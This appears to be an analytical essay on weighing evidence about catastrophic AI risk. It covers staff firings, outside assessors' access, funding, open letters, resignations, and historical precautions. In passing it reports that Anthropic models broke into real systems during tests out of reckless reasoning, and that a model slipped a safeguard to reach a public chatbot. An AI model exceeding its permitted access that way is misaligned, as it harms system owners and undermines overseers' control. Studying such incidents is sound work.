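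*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account republished by Hindustan Times, describes what OpenAI suspected. A news site had reported on the design of GPT-6 Astra, and the company thought someone had leaked secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Investigators found that some of the three fired researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him. The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details.

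Outsiders can't tell who is right. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not explain it. Companies with valuable secrets dismiss suspected leakers in every industry. If OpenAI did want to silence critics, it could have done so whether or not they were right. The dismissals therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of how dangerous AI is.

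They could still increase the danger by weakening OpenAI's defences. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. Outsiders can partly check this by looking at how much access OpenAI gives independent assessors. In September Altman promised assessors "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

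The agreements seem to fall short of the promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic also set limits when it gave METR access to its systems, telling staff not to share its models' designs.

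Political pressure may explain why OpenAI invited assessors. ITPro notes that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is more charitable, arguing that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge but are still good news because nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign them.

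The assessors' reports will be more informative than their appointment. But OpenAI will remove confidential information before publication, and METR has said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings from an earlier pilot. If the assessors published a finding that delayed an important product and OpenAI still extended their contracts, that would be hard to explain by public relations alone.

### Academic programmes

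The number of papers, grants and university posts about catastrophic AI risk depends on money as well as merit. People sometimes cite growth in these numbers as a sign that scholars have examined the danger and found it real. University research programmes might also seem to be more neutral evidence than company safety teams, because universities don't sell AI models.

If a foundation increases its annual grants for a subject from $10 million to $40 million, and each paper costs $100,000, the number of papers will rise from 100 to 400 a year even if nobody has discovered anything alarming. Some of the increase may just be relabelling, since a researcher who studies why image-recognition systems fail can call the project "AI safety" instead of "reliability" when money for safety is available.

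After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, increased its spending on defence against biological weapons from about $50 million a year to about $1.5 billion within two years. Research on anthrax grew rapidly as a result. The attack was good evidence that someone might use anthrax as a weapon, but the hundreds of papers that followed did not each add to that evidence.

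If a boom in papers is 90% likely in the high-risk world and 80% likely in the low-risk world, where philanthropic money could also produce one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Observing a boom then raises the estimate of overall risk from 3.5% to 3.8%. A small field is equally poor evidence of safety, because a serious danger may attract few researchers if nobody funds their work.

Money doesn't explain everything. Review panels reject some weak proposals, and good early results can attract both researchers and funders. An assessor can look for signs that separate merit from money, such as:

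- established researchers who switch to the subject although it pays no better than their old one
- programmes that continue after their original grant ends
- researchers who publish results that make the danger look smaller, even though their funder is worried about it
- successful attempts by sceptical laboratories to repeat important experiments.

The contents of the papers matter more than any of this. Someone who can understand an experiment should judge it by its design and results, not by how many other papers the same grant paid for.

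### Precautions followed by no disaster

Two historical cases show how hard it can be to tell a successful precaution from an unnecessary one.

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under strict precautions. The NIH issued detailed rules in 1976, and no epidemic followed.

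The lack of an epidemic is consistent with either a small hazard or a large one that the rules contained. Suppose someone in 1975 thought there was a 50% chance that the hazard was small, a 25% chance that it was large but the rules would work, and a 25% chance that it was large and the rules would fail. The lack of an epidemic rules out only the last possibility. The chance that the hazard was small rises to 67% and the chance that the rules prevented a disaster rises to 33%, so the first is still twice as likely as the second.

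Other evidence suggests that the hazard was mostly small. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Research grew enormously, and there was no epidemic. Biologists also tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, and found that the bacteria were much less able to infect mice than the virus was.

The Asilomar case also shows the limits of treating sacrifice as evidence of risk. The biologists postponed experiments that they wanted to do and that could have made their careers, so they clearly believed the danger might be real. Their caution was reasonable when so little was known, but the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared.

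The year-2000 problem was a flaw in software that stored years as two digits and might therefore treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars to find and fix it. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money.

The flaw was real. Programmers found it in many systems and could show in tests that those systems would fail. Some systems they missed did fail, including a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. It remains uncertain whether failures like this would have added up to a disaster.

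The best evidence on whether Y2K preparation was necessary comes from countries that did less of it. Italy and South Korea, for example, spent far less than the United States and also had few serious problems. This suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't prove that all of it was, because those countries depended less on old computer systems and got much of their software from foreign companies that had already repaired it.

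Such comparisons will be harder to make for AI. A company that takes few precautions may avoid trouble for years by copying safeguards that others developed, and if its system did cause a global catastrophe, the careful companies would suffer too. Records of failures that safeguards caught in time are more useful, like the lists of faulty programs that people repaired before 2000. The alarm on 20 September 2026 belongs in such a record because one safeguard failed and another worked, but one model's visit to a public chatbot is weak evidence of how bad things would have become without the alarm.

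## Interpreting open letters, resignations and warnings from company staff

Safety programmes reflect company decisions, but employees also speak for themselves. They sign letters, resign in public, or agree with a colleague who has resigned. To use these warnings as evidence, an assessor has to work out what the speakers claimed, why they spoke, and whether they knew anything that outsiders didn't.

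### Checking a signed statement

A signature shows that someone was willing to put their name to a particular text. To judge how much it reveals, an assessor should ask:

- What is the weakest belief that would lead someone to sign?
- How many people could have signed, and how many did?
- What did signing cost them, or earn them?
- Who organised the statement, and what did they want?

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Signing it commits a person to very little about the size of the risk. A 0.1% chance of losing eight billion people is eight million expected deaths, so someone who put the risk at 0.1% could sign as honestly as someone who put it at 50%. The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on scale with nuclear war",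 although the statement people signed compares the two only as priorities and not by probability.

The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so the names are genuine. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio. But nobody can calculate a response rate, because there was no fixed list of people who could have signed. According to the press release, the leaders of Meta, where the sceptic LeCun then worked, were notably absent.

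Signing didn't oblige anyone to do anything, though signatories may have risked disapproval. According to the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. The organisers hoped the statement would make the subject more respectable, as they wrote in their announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*. A short, broad sentence that many famous people could accept suited this aim. The statement is therefore good evidence against the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction, but almost no evidence about whether the risk is 1% or 30%.

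*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of the leading AI companies, had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories see a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They give no probability, don't mention extinction, and don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The L.A. Times later described the letter as urging the government to coordinate a global slowdown, which is a much stronger request.

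The personal comments published with the letter show how much the signatories' beliefs vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should introduce it deliberately.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes Andrew Trask's count of signatures by company, made on the evening of 28 July.

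| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

The 96% who didn't sign are not necessarily sceptics. Many probably never saw the letter, or do jobs unrelated to AI research, such as sales. If only 2,000 of Anthropic's staff did technical work and all its signatories were among them, 27% of its technical staff would have signed. Mowshowitz also points out that far more than 4% of the most prominent people signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

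Employees at some companies risked little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it himself, so Anthropic employees may have felt some pressure to sign. This could explain part of the gap between Anthropic's 9.8% and Google's 1.9%.

Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, praises its wording for attracting as many signatures as possible. The letter discusses preparing to act rather than acting, uses "pacing" instead of "pausing", and leaves out the worst dangers. But each of these choices also makes a signature less informative. Suppose such a letter would attract 1,000 signatures with 60% probability in the high-risk world and 40% in the low-risk world, where staff might still be uneasy about rapid progress. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the overall risk from 3.5% to 4.7%.

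### The warnings of September 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had worked on the early stages of training models for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His first post had passed 150 million views two days later, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026).

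Jacob Coxon's accusations were narrower than much of the coverage suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told an interviewer he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but feared it would have to as the race intensified. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

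Coxon's best-known claim, that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, includes no probability. It would be true whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%. About an hour and a half later, Hubinger gave his own estimate of over 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making systems far more capable than people act as people intend) and was not clearly on track to find one.

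Other researchers soon joined in. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts by several more researchers. One of them, Anna Wang, had worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and called the fear common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI found the pace of progress terrifying but said he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

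These endorsements are not independent. Chivers notes that Christiano, who warned of a near-term loss of control, wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. The people who replied to Coxon also chose to do so, and nobody counted the colleagues who read his posts and disagreed. An anonymous survey of all technical staff would be much better evidence of what they believe, especially since AI Impacts probably reaches too few of them.

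The dissenters objected to different parts of the warning. A Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, accepted that many insiders hold these fears but said they don't know enough about the world outside their companies to judge whether humanity would die. Some security experts thought the recent incidents called for better security rather than alarm about extinction.

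### What insiders know

Staff at AI companies can see unreleased models, internal measurements of progress, and unfinished safety research. They also hear what their colleagues say in private. The companies publish some of this information, so outsiders can judge that part for themselves.

| What insiders can see | What outsiders can examine | What stays mostly private |
|---|---|---|
| How models misbehave | Anthropic's risk reports, and both companies' accounts of break-ins | Most records of tests, and the behaviour of unreleased models |
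| How fast AI is automating research | Research that Anthropic published in June 2026 | The newest internal results |
| Plans for controlling superintelligence | Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has none yet | The details of unfinished work |
| Colleagues' fears | Public posts and signed letters | Conversations inside the companies |

Hubinger based his warning partly on published material. In a follow-up post, reproduced in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he cites Anthropic's latest Risk Report for the view that current models pose a low risk. He worries about superintelligence produced by AI systems that improve themselves, and he says this self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic expected. His warning is therefore less informative to anyone who has already read Anthropic's publications.

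Published evidence can also support different conclusions. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during three tests, and described these incidents mainly as failures in how it ran the tests. After finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who regards the incidents so far as generally security incidents. He declined to predict the future and thinks alignment is much harder than his own work. He and Coxon seem to disagree about what the break-ins imply for more capable systems, and internal records can't resolve that question.

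Most of the private information that has come out is about the mood inside the companies. Coxon said his colleagues at Anthropic used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time". This is good evidence that they expect the next year or two to be decisive, but it doesn't include any experimental result that would lead an outsider to agree.

Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is more useful. He is one of the people best placed to know, and he had little reason to invent something that reflects badly on his employer. But his admission doesn't show how likely AI systems are to need such a plan, or whether researchers will find one in time.

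### The claim that warnings are marketing

On the day the 2023 statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Critics raised the same suspicion in 2026. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argues that extinction warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that such warnings make the industry's work seem important enough to deserve unprecedented investment, and distract from the damage AI is already doing. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* points to the timing, since Anthropic was about to hold a public share sale at a projected valuation of $2 trillion.

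If marketing explained the warnings, we would expect them to come much more often from people with something to sell than from people without. We would also expect the warnings to have started when there were products to sell. Speakers would praise their own company as a safe choice, and would tone down their warnings when these threatened the company's revenue.

The evidence contradicts most of these predictions. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey to show that AI researchers without links to the big companies are worried too. He adds that the leaders who warn about AI today did so before they had AI companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. It is also not good advertising for a company when its head of alignment science announces that it has no plan.

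Alexander goes too far in calling the corporate explanations clearly false. His evidence shows that companies didn't invent the fear, but a company can still profit from a fear its leaders really have. Some of the people most worried about AI accuse Anthropic of this. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an opinion piece hostile to both sides, describes a "MisAnthropic Statement" whose signatories include Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. They say Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

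If executives already believed AI could be catastrophic before their companies existed, they can't have formed that belief from what they later saw inside. This timing is a reason not to dismiss their warnings as marketing, but it also makes the warnings weaker evidence of secret knowledge.

Whether a warning is profitable for a company depends on how likely governments are to act on it. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion, and a warning makes its products seem so powerful that its value rises by 1%, or $20 billion. If the warning also makes a long pause in AI development 5 percentage points more likely, and a pause would destroy 30% of the company's value, the expected loss is 5% × 30% × $2 trillion, or $30 billion, so the warning would be bad marketing. If it raised the chance of a pause by only 1 percentage point, the expected loss would be $6 billion and the warning would be profitable.

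In 2023 a binding pause was a remote possibility, so executives could sign a statement about extinction at little commercial risk. By September 2026 politicians were seriously discussing one. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, argues that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because calls for hearings and pauses could reduce revenue and damage both companies' plans to sell shares. Any damage was evidently not enough to stop Anthropic, whose shares have since begun trading.

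A company might also accept regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors more. This motive explains support for expensive licences better than it explains *Pacing the Frontier*, which concerns the most advanced research, done mainly by the signatories' own employers. But a slowdown that applied to everyone could still preserve the leading companies' advantage.

### Executives, current staff and people who resign

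The marketing argument fits some speakers much better than others.

| Speaker | What they may gain by warning | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | Investment, influence over new laws, a reputation for responsibility | Revenue, if governments impose a pause |
| Current employee | Approval from colleagues, a higher share price if the warning works as publicity | Their job or good relations at work, if the company disagrees |
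| Employee who resigns | Fame, book deals, a career in campaigning | Salary, unvested shares, future work in the industry |

Executives' warnings deserve the most suspicion because executives have the strongest commercial motives, but they also know the most about their companies' plans. An assessor should look for statements that no adviser would recommend, and for actions such as accepting a costly delay.

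Current employees share some of the executives' financial interests. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving, and denied that his fear was marketing. He is probably sincere, but his offer doesn't put his shares at risk unless someone can accept it. Voicing his fear may also have taken little courage at Anthropic, where the chief executive largely agreed with Coxon.

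Coxon gave up more, since he left Anthropic after four months and employees receive no shares until they have stayed for six. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. According to Big Technology, people who speak out may be rewarded in other ways, including podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at groups that campaign against AI, but this doesn't invalidate their warnings. Most people who resign can't count on these rewards. Before September 2026, hardly anyone outside the industry noticed when a safety researcher left. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon had no idea what would follow, and attributes the response to months of growing public unease. The number of people who read Coxon's posts is evidence of that unease rather than of how dangerous AI is.

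The size of the workforce also matters, because a large one can make at least one alarmed resignation likely whether the risk is low or high. Trask counts about 26,000 employees at the three companies. Suppose that one employee in 5,000 resigns each year with a public warning about catastrophe in the low-risk world, and twice as many do in the high-risk world. The chance of at least one such resignation each year is then 99.5% in the low-risk world and almost 100% in the high-risk world, so the fact that somebody resigned in alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 1. An assessor would learn more by counting the resignations, because the expected number is about five in the low-risk world and ten in the high-risk world. The count would still miss people who leave silently. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, says many people leave for Coxon's reasons and never make the news.

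### The slowdown call as a move against China

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. Beijing called the campaign Cold War-style fearmongering. On this reading, American companies want international limits to preserve their lead.

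President Trump objected for the opposite reason, that slowing down would let China catch up. Which of them is right depends on the terms of the slowdown. China would benefit if only American companies had to slow down, but stopping everyone at their current level would protect the American lead. Amodei wants both coordination between American companies and global cooperation, so we can't tell from his essay alone which effect he expects.

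Someone who believes AI is dangerous may want to stay ahead of China, because a dangerous technology is more frightening in a rival's hands. But Amodei could want the same thing if the technology were harmless, so his call is slightly weaker evidence of risk. Coxon is unlikely to have this motive, since he complained that companies use exaggerated fear of China as an excuse to go faster.

### Sincerity and accuracy

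Most of the dispute about marketing concerns whether the speakers mean what they say, but people who are completely sincere can still be wrong.

We can use the two-world model to separate these doubts. Suppose an insider has an 80% chance of being worried about catastrophe in the high-risk world and a 50% chance in the low-risk world, where colleagues might still persuade each other that the danger was great. If only worried insiders warn the public, and they are equally likely to do so in both worlds, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 80/50, or 1.6, and raises the overall risk to 5.0%. Now suppose half of worried insiders give warnings, and a fifth of unworried insiders do so for commercial reasons. The chance of a warning is then 44% in the high-risk world (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 35% in the low-risk world (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The ratio falls to about 1.3 and the risk to 4.1%.

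Under these assumptions, proving that every warning was sincere would raise the estimate by less than one percentage point. Learning how often insiders would be worried in a safe world would matter more. If that figure were 10% instead of 50%, a sincere warning would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the estimate to 14%.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) makes the main argument against the accuracy of these warnings. He says he has never seen anyone from this community explain convincingly how a superintelligent system that wanted power would kill everyone, and that they seem to know nothing about how war works. This is a fair criticism of a forecast of extinction. It has less force against a forecast that humans will permanently lose control, which wouldn't require killing everyone. Marcus's own confidence also doesn't rest on a tested theory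 of what such systems could do.

### Why many people speak at once

Zeteo remarks that the employees who agreed with Coxon seemed to have known about the danger for a long time and kept it to themselves. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. People misrepresent what they want or believe because they fear how others will react, and they stop when enough others have spoken. His 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* uses the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed stable until 1989 and then fell within months.

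Ten researchers might all privately put the risk at 10% but differ in how readily they speak publicly. One will speak whatever happens, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to nine. In that case, all ten eventually speak. But if the researcher who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead, only the first ever speaks. An outsider would see ten worried researchers in the first case and one in the second, although the researchers' beliefs about the risk are the same in both.

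A wave of warnings can therefore occur without anyone learning anything new about AI, because people may change what they say without changing what they believe. In an information cascade, by contrast, people change their beliefs because of what others say. Coxon described the conditions for such a wave of warnings when he wrote that executives and senior researchers use sensible language with the press but express fear in private.

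How much an outsider should learn from the wave of warnings depends on what they already believed. Someone who thought almost nobody at AI companies was worried should revise that estimate, but a reader of the 2023 statement, which Amodei and Altman signed, already had much of this information. The jump from a few public warnings in August to many in September doesn't show that the risk increased between those months.

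However, some of the speakers reported changing their minds. Christiano said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk, and Matthew Rahtz of Google, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, described the recent pace as a shock even after three years of testing what AI can do. These statements are evidence about new developments, mainly the speed of progress.

Preference falsification can also hide doubts about the risk. An Anthropic employee who puts the risk at 0.1% might be reluctant to contradict the head of alignment science, the chief executive and several friends. If so, before September staff may have seemed more confident than they were, and since then they may have seemed more worried than they are.

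### The Challenger engineers

A well-known case of insiders who were right is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers put the chance of a flight ending in disaster at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

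The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two flights ended in the loss of the crew. That result is more than 250,000 times as likely with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight as with a risk of 1 in 100,000. An outsider in 1985 who averaged the two groups' odds geometrically would have estimated a risk of about 1 in 3,000, which was also far too low.

Knowing whether someone is on the technical staff or in management is not enough to tell whether their view of a risk is right. Feynman reported that engineers at the company that made the shuttle's main engines put the risk of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300. And according to Marks, senior people at AI companies are more worried than junior ones, the reverse of the pattern at NASA.

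The engineers who were pessimistic about the space shuttle had directly relevant evidence. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters also warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. They had seen damaged seals after earlier flights. Their managers overruled them, and a seal failed. A warning from AI staff about a particular safeguard on a particular model can be this specific, and outsiders should then give it a lot of weight. Staff who estimate the chance of extinction from superintelligent AI have no comparable record of earlier systems to draw on.

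### How often warnings turn out to be false

The Challenger warning is famous because the engineers were right, so it can't show how often such warnings prove correct. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of acting against a danger that turned out not to exist. They concluded that only four were false alarms. One was the swine flu scare of 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Many of the others involved real risks, or risks that scientists were still debating.

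Four of the 88 cases, or less than 5%, were false alarms, but that is not the error rate for warnings in general. The study looked for regulatory mistakes, so a warning that governments ignored did not count as a false alarm even if the danger was imaginary. If experts issued 1,000 warnings, 900 of them false, and governments acted on only ten of the false ones, at most ten could appear in the study as false alarms. The 88 cases were also ones that critics had chosen to complain about, so they are not a random sample even of the dangers that governments regulated. Some of the unresolved cases may yet turn out to be false alarms.

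To measure how reliable warnings are, researchers would have to record them before anyone knows the outcome, and include the ones that nobody acts on. They could start such a register for AI company staff now. Each entry would need a specific event and a deadline. Coxon's prediction to the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 has a deadline, but it would be hard to score because he said "could" and didn't define "out of control".

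## Testing the sociological critiques

Several social scientists, philosophers and AI ethicists suspect that people throughout the field of AI safety, even if they are completely sincere, worry for reasons unrelated to danger. These critics attribute the field's growth to a close-knit community, a few rich donors, utopian ideas or the industry's own hype. If people would worry about AI even if it were harmless, their worry gives outsiders very little evidence that it is dangerous.

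### The origin of a belief and its truth

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a belief as false because of where it came from, for example by arguing that AI can't be dangerous because billionaires pay the people who study the danger. A dream is a poor reason to believe a chemical theory, but the theory can still be true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and later experiments confirmed the ring.

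A more careful argument avoids the fallacy. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who finds out they have taken the pill hasn't learned who won. But they have lost their reason to trust the belief, because the pill would have worked whoever had won. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. To debunk the worry about AI, a critic has to show two things:

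1. Something such as money or community caused the worry.
2. It would have caused about as much worry if AI were safe.

Critics tend to give plenty of evidence for the first claim and take the second for granted. The two-world model shows why they need both. Let c be the chance that social causes would produce a worried field whatever the truth. If they don't, suppose people judge the evidence, and a worried field then forms with 80% probability in the high-risk world and 10% in the low-risk world. In each world:

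chance of a worried field = c + (1 − c) × chance that the evidence produces one

| c | Chance in the high-risk world | Chance in the low-risk world | Likelihood ratio | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 10% | 8 | 14.4% |
| 20% | 84% | 28% | 3 | 7.9% |
| 50% | 90% | 55% | 1.6 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 98% | 91% | 1.1 | 3.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 3.5% |

A critic can weaken the field as evidence without explaining all of it. If social causes alone had a one-in-five chance of producing the field, that would already remove more than half of the increase in the estimate. A complete debunking would return the estimate to its starting point of 3.5% but give no reason to go lower. It also wouldn't affect direct evidence such as experiments, which anyone with the means can repeat regardless of who paid for them.

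The second claim can fail even when money caused the worry, because the donors may have had good reasons for giving it. Suppose a foundation's directors have a 60% chance of being convinced by the arguments about AI in the high-risk world and a 30% chance in the low-risk world, and will fund 500 research posts if convinced. The worry of those 500 researchers is then evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as the directors' decision. An outsider who learns that one foundation paid for all of them should still treat their worry as evidence, but give it roughly the weight of one opinion.

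The critics' explanations make different predictions, which we can check.

| Proposed cause | How it could produce worry | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Members recruit, train and cite one another | Few worried people outside the community |
| Donors | Grants pay for worried researchers | Less worry when the money disappears |
| Ideology | Believers expect AI to bring paradise or extinction | Little worry among people who reject the ideology |
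| Hype | Critics take companies' claims at face value | Independent tests that don't find the feared abilities |
| Expectations | Fear attracts money, and growth then looks like proof | A field that grows without new findings |
| Power | Forecasters gain influence by predicting disaster | Low estimates from people with nothing to gain |

### The community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked how the people who work on AI safety formed a community and what keeps it going. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four parts of its culture: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their main finding is that the community's social life and its research sustain each other.

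They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who wants to discuss the ethics of AI. The student joins a society that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, decides on a career reducing risks from AI, gets a job building language models, and spends evenings reading the community's papers on safety. The student therefore gets friends, career advice and information about the danger from the same people, and might have to give up the friends and advice after starting to doubt the danger.

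All this supports the first half of a debunking argument but has little bearing on the second. Cancer researchers also recruit students, award prizes and cite one another, and cancer is real. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and leave out parallel ones, so they have no comparison group to show whether AI safety depends on these practices more than other fields do. They argue that outsiders need to understand the community's culture to evaluate its claims, and they don't claim that the danger is imaginary.

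AI safety differs from cancer research in one way that helps the critics' case. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. Reviewers who don't share a field's assumptions are more likely to notice when those assumptions are wrong. With fewer such reviewers, a mistaken belief could last longer, which makes c larger.

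In the podcast discussion *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed adds that she and her colleagues saw forum posts suggesting that people play down a project's links to effective altruism. If people follow such advice, outsiders may think two organisations reached the same conclusion independently when both belong to the same movement.

### The donors

Much of the field's money comes from very few people. The largest donor has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mostly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours* reports that Coefficient Giving provides 80% of the funding for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that directs many people towards AI safety. Longterm Wiki is an unofficial source, so this figure is only a rough guide. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher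 at the institute Data & Society, says in the podcast discussion that non-profits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress.

Funding explains the community's size better than its origin. Ahmed and colleagues date the community to the early 2000s, long before donors gave it hundreds of millions of dollars, so those grants can't be why its first members were worried.

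Grants can also make researchers look more worried than they are. Ahmed mentions computer science professors who took money from the FTX Future Fund to get a term off from teaching and didn't look into the ideas behind the fund. It would have been a mistake to count their projects as a sign of alarm. But the example also shows that people can change what they work on for a grant without changing their beliefs.

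The Future Fund also provided an accidental test of what happens when funding disappears, because its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. Ahmed was studying the community at the time, and remembers asking her co-authors why their work would matter if the community dissolved within a year. The community grew instead, though it should have shrunk if it had depended mainly on FTX's money.

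The test is weak, however, because other large donors kept giving and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month. A better test would compare people who lost FTX grants with similar people funded by other donors. If many more of the first group had left the field two years later, money was keeping people in it. If those who left also lowered their estimates of the risk, money was supporting their belief in it as well.

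Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 study in which sceptics put the risk at 0.12%, and several winners of its essay contest that year argued that parts of the usual case for danger were weak. This is some evidence that it was not paying for a particular answer, since a donor doing so would be unlikely to publish results that contradict it. But a donor could publish a few sceptical essays and still favour one side by giving nearly all its money to people who are worried.

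### How large funding bias is in medicine

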